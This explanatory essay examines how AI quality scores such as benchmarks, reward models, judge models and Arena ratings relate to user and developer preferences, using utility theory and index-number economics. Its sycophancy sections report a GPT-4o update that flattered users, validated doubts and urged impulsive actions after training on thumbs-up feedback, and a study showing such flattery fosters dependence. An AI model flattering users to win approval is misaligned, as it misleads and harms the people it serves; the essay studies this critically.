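# Quality scores for AI systems and how far they track what developers and users prefer

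## Quality scores, and the preferences they stand in for

A quality score is a number used to rank an AI system, or one of its outputs, against others. Developers, the organisations that build or deploy these systems, use scores to steer training and to choose which version to release. Buyers use them to choose a product. Most of the scores discussed here are for large language models, which write text in reply to a request (a prompt) and power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

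Few people care about a quality score for its own sake. *What Matters in a Measure?* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2024), a paper about evaluating web search, compares a metric to a chef who inspects each plate before it leaves the kitchen. The chef can check that the chocolate ice cream tastes of chocolate and that the plate is the right size, and the restaurant may even base staff pay on such checks. But the restaurant wants customers to enjoy the meal and come back. A score that stands in for something harder to measure is called a proxy. Quality scores for AI systems are usually proxies for people's preferences between outputs or between systems.

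### How the scores come about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Usually a program compares the model's answer with a stored one, or runs the model's code against prepared tests, and the score is the share of tasks the model gets right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of the marking, while only 17.1% used a language model as the marker and 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching can't mark a cover letter or advice about a quarrel, because there is no right answer to match.

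Reward models cover such cases by learning from people. Raters choose between replies to the same prompt, and developers train a model on these choices to predict the preferred reply. As *JudgeBench* (2024) points out, the reward model gives each reply its own score, and the reply with the higher score counts as better. Developers mostly use reward models in training, where the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

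A judge model is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs using a list of criteria, or rubric (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed the method for chatbots and compared the judges' verdicts with those of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. The instructions vary considerably. For example, one prompt that *JudgeBench* tests tells the judge to write its own answer first, then analyse both replies, and then pick a winner.

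Other ratings come straight from people's votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a public website where a visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models side by side and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The designers chose comparisons over absolute marks because it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading standard. To turn votes into ratings they fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength *s* such that the odds of a voter preferring A to B equal the ratio of their strengths:

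P(voter prefers A to B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

If model A has twice the strength of model B, voters should pick A two times in three. Leaderboards publish the logarithm of the strength, scaled and shifted to give convenient numbers. On the scale in *RSI Arena* (2026), the average model scores 1000. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should get 64% of the votes in their contests, provided that both write in the same style.

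### Whose preferences

A score might stand for what the developer wants, what the user chooses, or the user's welfare. These often agree. For example, a programmer who asks for code will choose working code over broken code and be better off with it, and the developer wants to supply it. But the three diverged at OpenAI in April 2025.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well on benchmark-style tests. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare how it fares. Training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI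 thinks helped to weaken the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released the update. It began to withdraw it three days later.

So users' choices favoured the update, while the developer's stated wishes and users' welfare both counted against it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, discourages sycophancy, and the company acknowledged risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance. But the post names risks without measuring harm, so it provides little evidence about welfare.

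*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The experiment measured judgements and intentions, so it doesn't show that anyone's life went worse, and part of the harm presumably falls on the other person in the conflict. Still, the results are in the direction that the OpenAI episode would suggest. Cheng and colleagues add that developers have little incentive to curb a behaviour that drives engagement. A developer's commercial interest would then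 favour what users choose, regardless of its published principles.

The reply a user chooses, the reply that does them the most good, and the reply the developer prefers can all be different. Suppose someone who has fallen out with their sister asks a chatbot whether they were in the wrong. The chatbot could flatter the user by taking their side, candidly explain how the sister may have seen things and suggest a phone call, or refuse by saying that it does not advise on family disputes. The user may well choose the flattering reply, the candid reply may do them the most good, and a developer nervous about complaints may prefer the refusal.

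In practice, quality scores tend to mix the preferences of different groups. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an OpenAI paper, states unusually plainly whose preferences its training data reflected. Hired labelers, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, compared the model outputs. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelers' instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts. The paper adds that those customers do not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone the models affect.

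Vote-based ratings also involve decisions of this kind. People prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, so *RSI Arena* estimates how much style sways the votes and removes that effect from its main rating. The public Arena leaderboard has shown a rating with such a correction by default since May 2025. The correction is well justified if length wins votes without helping anyone. But the published rating then represents what users would have chosen between answers of matching style, rather than what they did choose, and it assumes that a preference for bullet points should not count.

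Other people also have a stake. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that assistants must answer to the competing claims of users, developers and society. Users also differ among themselves. OpenAI concedes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default personality can suit every preference.

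### Orderings, utility functions and scales

A preference ordering is a ranking of alternatives, from better to worse, by one person or organisation. Ties are fine. In the example of the quarrel, the user's ordering might run: flattering reply, candid reply, refusal. A utility function puts numbers on an ordering. It gives a higher number to whatever the person prefers and equal numbers to whatever they find equally good. In symbols, *u* is a utility function for an ordering if *u*(x) > *u*(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y, and *u*(x) = *u*(y) exactly when they find x and y equally good. (Some preferences admit no such function, for instance if somebody prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.)

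Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit the user's ordering, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Assigning flattery 100 doesn't show that the user is enormously fond of it, because the ordering doesn't show how strong a preference is. Numbers that convey only order form an ordinal scale. Class rank is the standard example, because the student in first place may be slightly or far ahead of the student in second.

Differences between temperatures in Celsius can be compared. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is twice the step from 10 to 15, and this stays true in Fahrenheit, where 10, 15 and 20 degrees become 50, 59 and 68. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is only a convention, and in Fahrenheit 68 is not twice 50. A scale with meaningful differences and an arbitrary zero is called an interval scale. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, which makes doubling meaningful.

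A student with 80 correct answers on an exam has twice as many as a student with 40, so as a count of correct answers the mark is on a ratio scale. As a measure of how much students know, it can usually be relied on only to rank them, because the gaps between marks depend on how many easy and hard questions the examiner set. The same is true of benchmark scores.

In a preprint of the sycophancy study, posted under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality on a scale from 1 to 7. But a percentage is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, which this one lacks. A rise from 5 to 5.5 is 10%, but if the same seven boxes were numbered 0 to 6, the same rise would be from 4 to 4.5, or 12.5%. Averaging the answers also assumes that the boxes are equally far apart. In the published version, Cheng and colleagues refitted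 their results with a statistical model that drops this assumption, and their conclusions barely changed. The direction of the effects therefore looks solid, but the percentages are not a reliable measure of their size.

Arena-style ratings, like Celsius temperatures, have an arbitrary zero. Adding 500 to every system's rating changes no predicted vote, as Chiang and colleagues note, so a system rated 1400 is not 1.4 times as good as one rated 1000. The gap between two ratings measures how votes split, not how strongly voters prefer one system to the other. If every voter finds A very slightly better than B, A wins every vote and the gap is huge. If 64% of voters find A vastly better and the rest find it slightly worse, the gap is 100 points.

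Because the zero is arbitrary, the rating also has no point at which a system becomes good enough. Arena does collect some information about this, because voters can choose "both are bad" as well as either side or a tie. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models a "both are bad" vote as a sign that even the better answer fell short of the voter's threshold. A system could lead the ranking even if most of its answers fell below that threshold.

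### Three strengths of tracking

Claims that a score tracks preferences vary in strength. The strongest is that the score measures preferences exactly, so that ten extra points mean the same improvement anywhere on the scale. This requires cardinal information, which shows how much better one alternative is than another as well as which is better. A computable score that meets this standard for a stated class of preferences is an exact index. A weaker claim is that the score is an ordinal index, which ranks alternatives correctly but whose spacing means nothing. The weakest claim is that score and preferences are correlated, so that people tend to prefer systems with higher scores.

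Any exact measure also ranks systems in the right order. Correlation guarantees neither exactness nor the right order, as four invented systems show. The second column gives how good each system seems to users, assuming for now that this can be measured on an interval scale.

| System | Users' valuation | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Birch | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cedar | 80 | 90 | 30 |
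| Elm | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| Correlation with users' valuation | | 0.98 | 0.78 |

Score P has a correlation of 0.98 with user preference, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, but it ranks Cedar first when users prefer Elm. Score Q ranks all four systems correctly, even though its correlation is only 0.78. P's correlation is high because of the wide gap between the two weak systems and the two strong ones, which nobody doubted. Choosing the best system depends on the narrow gap between the top two. Correlating ranks instead of values helps here (P drops to 0.8 and Q rises to 1), but in a field of a hundred systems, swapping the top two would leave the rank correlation above 0.9999.

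How much harm P does depends on what it is used for. A buyer who only wants to avoid Ash and Birch can rely on it, and one who picks Cedar loses 10 points out of 90. Calculating that loss requires cardinal information, meaning how much users prefer one system to another. If we know only the users' ordering, their column could equally be 10, 20, 30 and 1000. Picking Cedar would then lose 970 points out of 1000, and the correlation of score P would fall from 0.98 to about 0.50, even though every user still ranks the systems the same way. A correlation with preferences has a definite value only if the distances between the preference values are meaningful.

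The reward model with the top benchmark score can be the wrong one to use. *RewardBench 2* (2025) ranks reward models by how well they pick the best of four replies, and its scores correlate with how useful the models are later on. But in the paper's experiments, choosing the highest scorer did not ensure a good language model after training. Results can get much worse when the reward model comes from a different model family than the language model being trained. The best choice therefore depends on what the developer is training, which a single ranking can't reflect.

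### Validity

Suppose a model answers 430 of 500 benchmark questions correctly. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Validity* points out that people rarely care about those 500 questions themselves. They use the score to infer a construct, psychologists' term for something that cannot be observed directly, such as reasoning ability. Validity concerns whether the score supports that inference. Adding questions or improving the statistics gives a more precise estimate of how the model does on questions of this kind, but the extra precision doesn't help if doing well on them has little to do with reasoning.

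The chapter's example is a coding benchmark whose rankings hardly change from one run to the next. Its questions came from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are those whose training data included that site, so the scores are repeatable but measure memory. Judge models can fail in much the same way. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) observe in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. Two of the 21 judges they tested came uncomfortably close to this. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B scored above 0.95 for repeatability, but their verdicts departed from an even split between the two positions by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points respectively.

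No single statistic establishes validity, so researchers gather several kinds of evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard tests. Different benchmarks for mathematical reasoning should agree with one another, and the pattern of agreement should distinguish them from benchmarks of other abilities. Another approach compares a benchmark with an outside criterion, often Arena ratings, but the votes behind those ratings also need validating. There is good reason to think they represent what Arena's visitors choose but, after the sycophancy experiments, much less reason to think they represent what is good for those visitors. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

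## When an ordering of outputs can be written as one number

A person's preferences may have no utility function, in which case no score can rank outputs as that person does, however much data its designers collect. For a finite set of outputs, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Both conditions apply to the relation "at least as good as", which holds when the person prefers one output to another or finds the two equally good.

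Completeness means that, for any two outputs x and y, the person finds x at least as good as y, y at least as good as x, or both. If both hold, the person is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Preferences that a utility function represents must satisfy both conditions, because the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive.

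For a finite set of outputs, the two conditions are also sufficient. To prove this, we can score each output by counting the outputs, itself included, that the person ranks no higher than it. In the family quarrel example, the refusal scores 1, the candid reply 2 and the flattering reply 3. If we add a second candid reply that the person likes exactly as much as the first, the scores become 1, 3, 3 and 4.

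Scoring each output by the number of outputs the person ranks no higher than it always reproduces the person's ordering. Suppose x is at least as good as y. By transitivity, every output that ranks no higher than y also ranks no higher than x, so x's count is at least as large as y's. If x is strictly better, its count includes x itself and y's does not, so x scores higher. If they tie, each count is at least as large as the other, so they are equal. By completeness, every pair of outputs falls under one of these cases.

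Squaring the counts gives another utility function, and so does any change of scale that keeps larger numbers larger. Any two utility functions for the same ordering differ only by such a change. As on any ordinal scale, the spacing between the numbers doesn't measure how strongly the user prefers one output to another. Adding the second candid reply widened the gap between refusal and flattery from 2 to 3, though the user's view of both stayed the same.

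### Cycles

Suppose a user judges replies on accuracy, tone and brevity, and prefers whichever of two replies wins on more of these. Reply A is the most accurate, then B, then C. B has the best tone, then C, then A. C is the briefest, then A, then B. The user then prefers A to B (accuracy and brevity), B to C (accuracy and tone), and C to A (tone and brevity). Majority votes among several people can form the same kind of cycle.

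If reply A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, no utility function can represent those preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. The counting method gives all three replies a score of 2, which wrongly makes them tie.

Many philosophers and economists regard cyclic preferences as irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the best-known argument, the money pump. Someone who holds A would pay a little to swap it for C, then to swap C for B, then to swap B for A, and could go on paying forever. The entry notes that the argument assumes each swap is always worth some payment, whatever the person has already spent. Even if nobody exploits the cycle, a developer with cyclic preferences between three candidate releases will prefer another candidate to whichever one it picks.

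### Continuity and strict priority

Counting doesn't work for infinitely many outputs, because the counts can be infinite. But every text is a finite string of characters, so we can list all possible texts, shortest first, and assign each a number in turn. A text that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. Any other text gets a number that ranks it correctly among the earlier ones, which is always possible because there is another number between any two different numbers. So every complete and transitive ordering of texts has a utility function.

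Complete and transitive preferences may have no utility function when alternatives vary continuously, as when a developer compares possible systems by accuracy and speed and each can take any value in a range. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that such preferences have a continuous utility function if the preferences are also continuous. Preferences are continuous if, whenever x is better than y, everything close enough to x is better than everything close enough to y.

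Continuity rules out preferences that reverse after an arbitrarily small change. Suppose a developer ranks systems by accuracy and looks at speed only to break ties. Of two systems with 90% accuracy, the developer prefers the faster one. But if the faster system's accuracy falls by a millionth of a percentage point, the developer prefers the slower one, however slow it is. Economists call this a lexicographic preference because it works like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

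Strict priority doesn't always prevent a utility function. Suppose a developer has a yes-or-no safety rule, prefers any reply that keeps the rule to any reply that breaks it, and otherwise goes by quality, which it marks from 0 to 100. Then this score works:

score = quality, plus 101 if the reply keeps the rule

The best possible output that breaks the rule gets 100, and the worst possible output that follows it gets 101. A bonus of 1000 for following the rule would work equally well. The same formula works if the rule is a threshold on something continuous, such as a risk of harm of at most 1%. Those preferences jump at the threshold, so they are not continuous, but the formula still represents them. Continuity therefore guarantees a utility function but is not necessary for one.

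The priorities can also be reversed, so that quality comes first and the safety rule only breaks ties. If quality can then take any value between 0 and 100, no utility function exists. Dean's lecture slides, *Utility Maximization 2*, contain a proof that covers this case. If such a function existed, it would give a rule-keeper a higher number than a rule-breaker at each level of quality, leaving a gap between the two numbers. Gaps at different levels could not overlap, because even a rule-breaker outranks a rule-keeper of lower quality. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of quality would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because one can arrange all fractions in a list (first, second, third and so on), and Georg Cantor showed that no such list can include every number between 0 and 100.

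The same argument applies if the second criterion also varies continuously, because any two of its values can take the place of "keeps the rule" and "breaks the rule". So an ordering that ranks outputs by accuracy and uses speed only to break ties has no utility function either. A weighted sum of the two can't reproduce this ordering, even with a very large weight on accuracy, because a gain in speed would still outweigh a small enough loss of accuracy.

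In practice, rounding removes the difficulty. A developer that rounds quality to whole numbers can double the quality mark and add 1 if the system keeps the rule. A leaderboard is finite, so the counting method also works there, but the resulting number depends on which other systems are on the board. No fixed formula turns exact measurements of the two criteria into the right number for every possible system.

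A developer can also keep the criteria separate instead of combining them into one number. *The Foundations of Utility* (Chipman, 1960) represents an ordering by giving each alternative a list of numbers and comparing the lists in dictionary order. The economist Mandler shows that yes-or-no criteria in strict priority can represent any complete and transitive preference, though this may require infinitely many criteria. A short checklist can still be reduced to a single number. With three items in strict priority, for example, the first can be worth 4 points, the second 2 and the third 1.

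### Ties, bad answers and incomparable answers

A user's preferences can be incomplete even when they contain no cycle. A user may have no preference between two replies and yet not find them equally good, because one is more accurate, the other is kinder, and the user hasn't settled how much accuracy a kinder tone is worth. If the user found the replies equally good, correcting a minor slip in one would make it the better reply, but a user who can't compare them may still be undecided after the correction.

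The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes kinds of incomplete preferences by whether anything could complete them. A person may only lack information, as when a programmer has not yet run two pieces of code. In other cases, further thought could settle the matter in more than one way. In still others, nothing settles it, because the advantages on each side cannot be measured on a common scale.

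Arena records the same "tie" vote whether a visitor finds the two answers equally good, cannot tell them apart or cannot weigh their different merits. A vote of "Both are bad", which made up 17.1% of the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, means that neither answer reached the voter's threshold. The voter may still clearly prefer one of the two, but the vote does not record that preference.

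Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equal. The Bradley-Terry method that Arena adopted in 2023 counted a draw as one win and one loss for each model, which pulls their ratings together. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on three sets of Arena data in which draws made up roughly 30–40% of the votes. They ran four rating systems, with and without updates for draws, and predicted each vote from the ratings at that point. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved accuracy by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though the predicted votes still included draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

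Draws were about a third more likely on the easiest prompts and on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings had little effect. This suggests that many draws are real ties between outputs but poor evidence that the models are equal. For example, two models may both correctly name the capital of France even if one is far better at law. Ignoring draws improved accuracy only slightly, though, and GPT-4.1 labeled the prompts for difficulty and objectivity, so this explanation of the draws is less certain than the finding that ignoring them helps.

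Even genuine ties may not fit a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so finds them equally good, but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Indifference is then not transitive. One remedy is to keep a single number *u* for each cup but add a threshold δ, so that the drinker prefers x to y only when *u*(x) − *u*(y) > δ. A tie then means that the two numbers differ by at most δ.

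Judge models can hide incomplete preferences by nearly always picking a winner. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to judge pairs of answers that people had already voted on. The model called only 4.25% of the single-turn cases ties, including cases where both answers were poor. It agreed with 2,298 of the human verdicts that named a winner, but picked the opposite winner in 1,102 cases. Requiring a rater to choose one of two answers also produces data that look complete, whether or not the rater's preferences are.

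### One utility function or several

Robert Aumann proposed in 1962 that a single utility function could still partly represent incomplete preferences. Whenever a person prefers x to y, x gets the higher number, but a higher number for x doesn't necessarily mean the person prefers x. Such a score is always consistent with the user's preferences, but it also ranks pairs that the user can't compare, and the numbers don't show which pairs these are.

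A set of utility functions can distinguish having no ranking of two outputs from being indifferent between them. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) defines output x as at least as good as output y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a number as y. If some functions give x the higher number and others give y the higher number, the person has no ranking of the pair. If every function gives the two outputs equal numbers, the person is indifferent.

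For example, suppose a user rates three replies for accuracy and warmth, and is sure only that accuracy should count for between 30% and 70% of the total.

| Reply | Accuracy | Warmth | Total at 30% accuracy | Total at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Each weight gives one utility function. A and B beat C at every weight, so the user prefers both to C. But B beats A when accuracy counts for 30%, and A beats B when it counts for 70%, so the user has no ranking of those two. Raising A's warmth from 3 to 4 gives a new output, A+, which beats A at every weight. A+ totals 5.2 at 30% and 6.8 at 70%, so it still loses to B at 30% and beats B at 70%, and the user has no ranking of A+ and B either. If A and B had been tied, the extra warmth would have put A+ ahead of B. If the user later decides that accuracy should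 count for at least 60%, A beats B at every remaining weight.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, extend this to lotteries, in which chance decides the outcome. Choosing between AI systems is a choice between lotteries, because the same prompt can produce different outputs. They show that, under a technical condition on the set of outcomes, a set of utility functions represents any preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility other than completeness. A person prefers one lottery to another when its average utility is at least as high under every function in the set and higher under at least one.

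An organisation may need several functions even if each of its members needs only one. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) notes that an incomplete preference can consist of the comparisons on which a group of people with complete preferences all agree. A developer could have such a preference if its safety and product teams disagree about two releases. A leaderboard that accurately showed this preference would give a partial ranking, possibly with several systems at the top not ranked against each other. To publish one number per system, somebody has to choose one of the functions or a way of combining them.

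### What choices can refute

Nobody can observe a utility function directly, but a user's choices can show that none fits. If a user's pairwise choices express a strict preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, this cycle rules out any utility function. If a finite set of strict pairwise preferences contains no cycle, some utility function fits them all, even if the user never compared some of the pairs. Choices from larger menus can also rule one out, for instance if a user strictly prefers A when offered A, B and C but strictly prefers B when offered only A and B.

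Finding no cycle among three outputs is weak evidence of a consistent ordering, because someone who tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would avoid a cycle three times in four. With ten outputs and all 45 pairs, they would avoid one about once in ten million attempts. Arena's votes can't be used to check a single visitor's preferences between outputs for cycles, because each vote normally compares a new pair of answers.

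Experiments find cycles in people's choices, but a cycle doesn't show which condition has failed. If forced to choose, the user who can't rank B against A or A+ might pick A over B on one occasion and B over A+ on another, and would certainly pick A+ over A. Those three choices form a cycle because the user's underlying preferences are incomplete, even though they are transitive.

We can use a user's choices under a budget to test whether one number can represent their preferences and, if it can't, to measure the size of the failure. Suppose a user has $10 a month to spend on requests to three models, always prefers more requests to fewer, and buys as follows.

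| Month | 100 requests to Oak | 100 requests to Pine | 100 requests to Yew | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $10 | $9 | $12 | 100 to Oak |
| February | $12 | $10 | $9 | 100 to Pine |
| March | $9 | $12 | $10 | 100 to Yew |

In January the user could have bought 111 requests to Pine but chose 100 to Oak, so 100 to Oak must be better than 100 to Pine. By the same reasoning, February's choice puts Pine above Yew, and March's puts Yew above Oak. No two choices conflict, because each month the third option was too expensive, but all three together form a cycle.

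Sydney Afriat's theorem, from 1967, says when a finite set of such purchases fits a utility function. It looks for a number *U* for each purchase and a positive number λ for each month, roughly the value of an extra dollar, such that for any two months s and t:

*U*(s) ≤ *U*(t) + λ(t) × (cost of purchase s at month t's prices − amount spent in month t)

With t as January and s as February, the bracket is 9 − 10, so Pine's *U* must be lower than Oak's. The other two months require Yew's to be lower than Pine's and Oak's to be lower than Yew's, and all three can't hold at once. Afriat proved that the numbers exist exactly when the purchases contain no such cycle. In that case, the purchases also fit a utility function that is continuous and has, roughly, diminishing returns. A finite set of purchases therefore can't rule out a continuous utility function unless it rules out every utility function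 for which more is better. The condition that more is better is needed because a function that gave everything the same number would fit any purchases.

Afriat also proposed an index of how close purchases come to fitting a utility function. It reduces every month's budget to the same fraction of what the user spent, and counts a purchase as better than an alternative only if the alternative costs less than the reduced budget. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. Here it is 0.9, because the rejected alternatives cost $9, which is not less than a budget reduced to $9. If they had cost $5, the index would have been 0.5, a much more serious failure. An index of 1 means that the purchases fit some utility function, but it is informative only if the purchases could have formed a cycle. If prices had stayed the same while the user's budget grew each month, the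 purchases could not have formed a cycle, however the user spent the whole budget.

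## Exact indices, which measure how much better one system is

Two utility functions can rank outputs in the same order but put very different gaps between them, so measuring how much better one system is requires choosing a unit first. Economists faced this problem when they tried to measure the cost of living. A price rise makes people worse off, but nobody can observe the loss of utility, so economists measured it in money, as the extra amount a person would have to spend to be as well off as before.

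### The true cost-of-living index

A. A. Konüs, an economist at the Conjuncture Institute in Moscow, published the idea in Russian in 1924. An English translation followed as Konüs (1939), *The Problem of the True Index of the Cost of Living*. His index takes the least that a person must spend to reach some level of utility at the new prices, and divides it by the least they would have needed at the old prices. If C(*u*, prices) is the lowest cost of reaching utility *u*, then:

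true index = C(*u*, new prices) / C(*u*, old prices)

Suppose a firm buys two AI services, one for coding tasks and one for translation tasks.

| Year | Price of a coding task | Price of a translation task | Purchases | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 | $1 | 50 coding, 50 translation | $100 |
| Second | $4 | $1 | 50 coding, 200 translation | $400 |

Suppose also that the firm's utility is the square root of the product of its coding tasks and its translation tasks. In the first year that gives √(50 × 50) = 50. Repeating those purchases at the second year's prices would cost $250, but the firm could reach the same utility with 25 coding tasks and 100 translation tasks for $200. The true index is therefore 200/100, or 2.

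A statistician who sees the prices and purchases but not the utility function can't calculate this directly. The Laspeyres index compares the cost of the old purchases in both years, which gives 250/100 = 2.5. This is too high because it ignores the firm's ability to buy more of whatever stayed cheap. The Paasche index compares the cost of the new purchases in both years, which gives 400/250 = 1.6. This is too low for the same reason. Konüs proved that the Laspeyres index is never below the true index at the old level of utility, because the old purchases are one way of reaching that level and the cheapest way can't cost more. By a similar argument, the Paasche index is never above the true index at the new level. He also proved that the true index lies between the two at the level of utility given by some mix of the old and new purchases.

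### When the reference level does not matter

The true index may depend on which level of utility we hold fixed. *How to Measure Living Standards and Productivity* (Oulton, 2009) gives the example of a 20% rise in food prices. A poor household that spends 60% of its budget on food needs close to 12% more income to be as well off as before, while a modern British household that spends 15% on food needs at most 3% more. Both figures are correct, so no single number measures how much the cost of living rose.

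A single number exists if preferences are homothetic, meaning that multiplying all the quantities in two bundles by the same factor never changes which bundle is better. At given prices, a buyer with such preferences divides a large budget in the same proportions as a small one. Samuelson (1972), in *Unification Theorem for the Two Basic Dualities of Homothetic Demand Theory*, notes that a utility function then serves as "an unequivocal measure of real output".

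To prove this, we choose a utility function that doubles whenever all quantities double, which is possible when preferences are homothetic. Reaching a utility of 100 then costs 100 times as much as reaching a utility of 1, so C(*u*, prices) = *u* × C(1, prices). The *u* appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Konüs's index and cancels. In *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (2021), Diewert traces this branch of the theory to Ronald Shephard and to Samuelson and Swamy's *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* (1974), but adds that Konüs and the mathematician S. S. Byushgens had already proved the result in 1926.

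In the firm's case, utility rises from √(50 × 50) = 50 to √(50 × 200) = 100. The second year's purchases are twice as good as the first year's in the sense that the firm finds them exactly as good as double the first year's purchases, or 100 tasks of each kind. The firm isn't necessarily twice as satisfied, because the factor of two comes from the choice to measure utility in quantities of goods. An exact index therefore provides cardinal information without measuring how strongly anyone feels.

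Real consumers don't have homothetic preferences. The statistician Ernst Engel found in 1857 that food's share of household spending falls as total spending rises. Oulton cites a later study that confirmed this in some 40 surveys from about 30 countries. Buyers of AI may well behave similarly. For example, a firm with a small budget might spend nearly all of it on answering customers' emails and start buying coding help only as the budget grows.

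A money measure of utility works for such buyers too. We fix one set of prices and assign each level of utility the least spending that would reach it at those prices. The firm's two levels of utility are worth $100 and $200 at the first year's prices, and $200 and $400 at the second year's. The ratio is 2 either way because the firm's preferences are homothetic. With other preferences, a money measure still puts everything in the right order, but the ratio depends on the prices we fix.

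Jaravel and Lashkari (2022), in *Measuring growth in consumer welfare with income-dependent preferences*, estimate how much this matters for American households. They find that, at 2019 prices, the uncorrected measure understates average real consumption in 1955 by 11.5%. Correcting it lowers estimated annual growth from 1955 to 2019 by 0.18 percentage points, a small difference each year that becomes substantial over six decades.

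### Exact and superlative formulas

An index formula may use only observable prices and quantities. It is exact for a class of preferences if it equals the true ratio of utilities for every buyer in the class who spends optimally. Diewert and Zelenyuk (2023), in *On the problem of the purchasing power of money*, credit Konüs and Byushgens with pioneering such formulas in a 1926 paper that had apparently never appeared in English before. The modern theory takes its name from Diewert (1976), *Exact and superlative index numbers*.

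Irving Fisher's "ideal" index is the best-known example. Its quantity version is the geometric mean of two ratios, each of which divides the cost of the second year's purchases by the cost of the first year's. One ratio uses the old prices and the other uses the new prices. The firm's second-year purchases cost 2.5 times as much as its first-year purchases at the old prices ($250 against $100) and 1.6 times as much at the new prices ($400 against $250). The index is √(2.5 × 1.6) = 2, which is exactly the factor by which the firm's utility rose.

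This is not a coincidence. With *x* coding tasks and *y* translation tasks, Fisher's index is exact for utility functions of the form

*u* = √(*ax*² + 2*bxy* + *cy*²)

provided that more is better and the buyer prefers a mixture to extremes over the relevant range. The firm's utility function is the case where *a* and *c* are 0 and *b* is ½. To see why the formula works, write *m* for the mixed expression *ax*₀*x*₁ + *b*(*x*₀*y*₁ + *x*₁*y*₀) + *cy*₀*y*₁, where the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the first and second year.

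When a buyer spends optimally, each price divided by total spending equals the marginal utility of that good divided by total utility. So the new purchases cost *m*/*u*₀² times as much as the old ones at the old prices, and the old purchases cost *m*/*u*₁² times as much as the new ones at the new prices. Dividing the first ratio by the second cancels *m* and leaves (*u*₁/*u*₀)². For the firm, *m* is 6,250 and the two ratios are 2.5 and 0.625. Dividing them gives 4, so *u*₁/*u*₀ is 2. The statistician doesn't need to know *a*, *b* or *c*, because the prices reflect how the buyer values each good.

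Diewert calls an index superlative if it is exact for a flexible utility function or cost function. For homothetic preferences, a function is flexible if it has enough adjustable parameters to match the level, slopes and curvature of any smooth function of this kind at any chosen point. Fisher's index is superlative, and so is the Törnqvist price index, which raises each price ratio to the power of that good's average share of spending and multiplies the results. Coding took half of the firm's spending in both years, so the Törnqvist index is 4^½ × 1^½ = 2, which is again the true answer. This index is exact for preferences under which the logarithm of cost is a quadratic function of the logarithms of prices and utility. These preferences need not be homothetic, but if they are not, the index is exact only at the geometric mean of the two years' utility levels.

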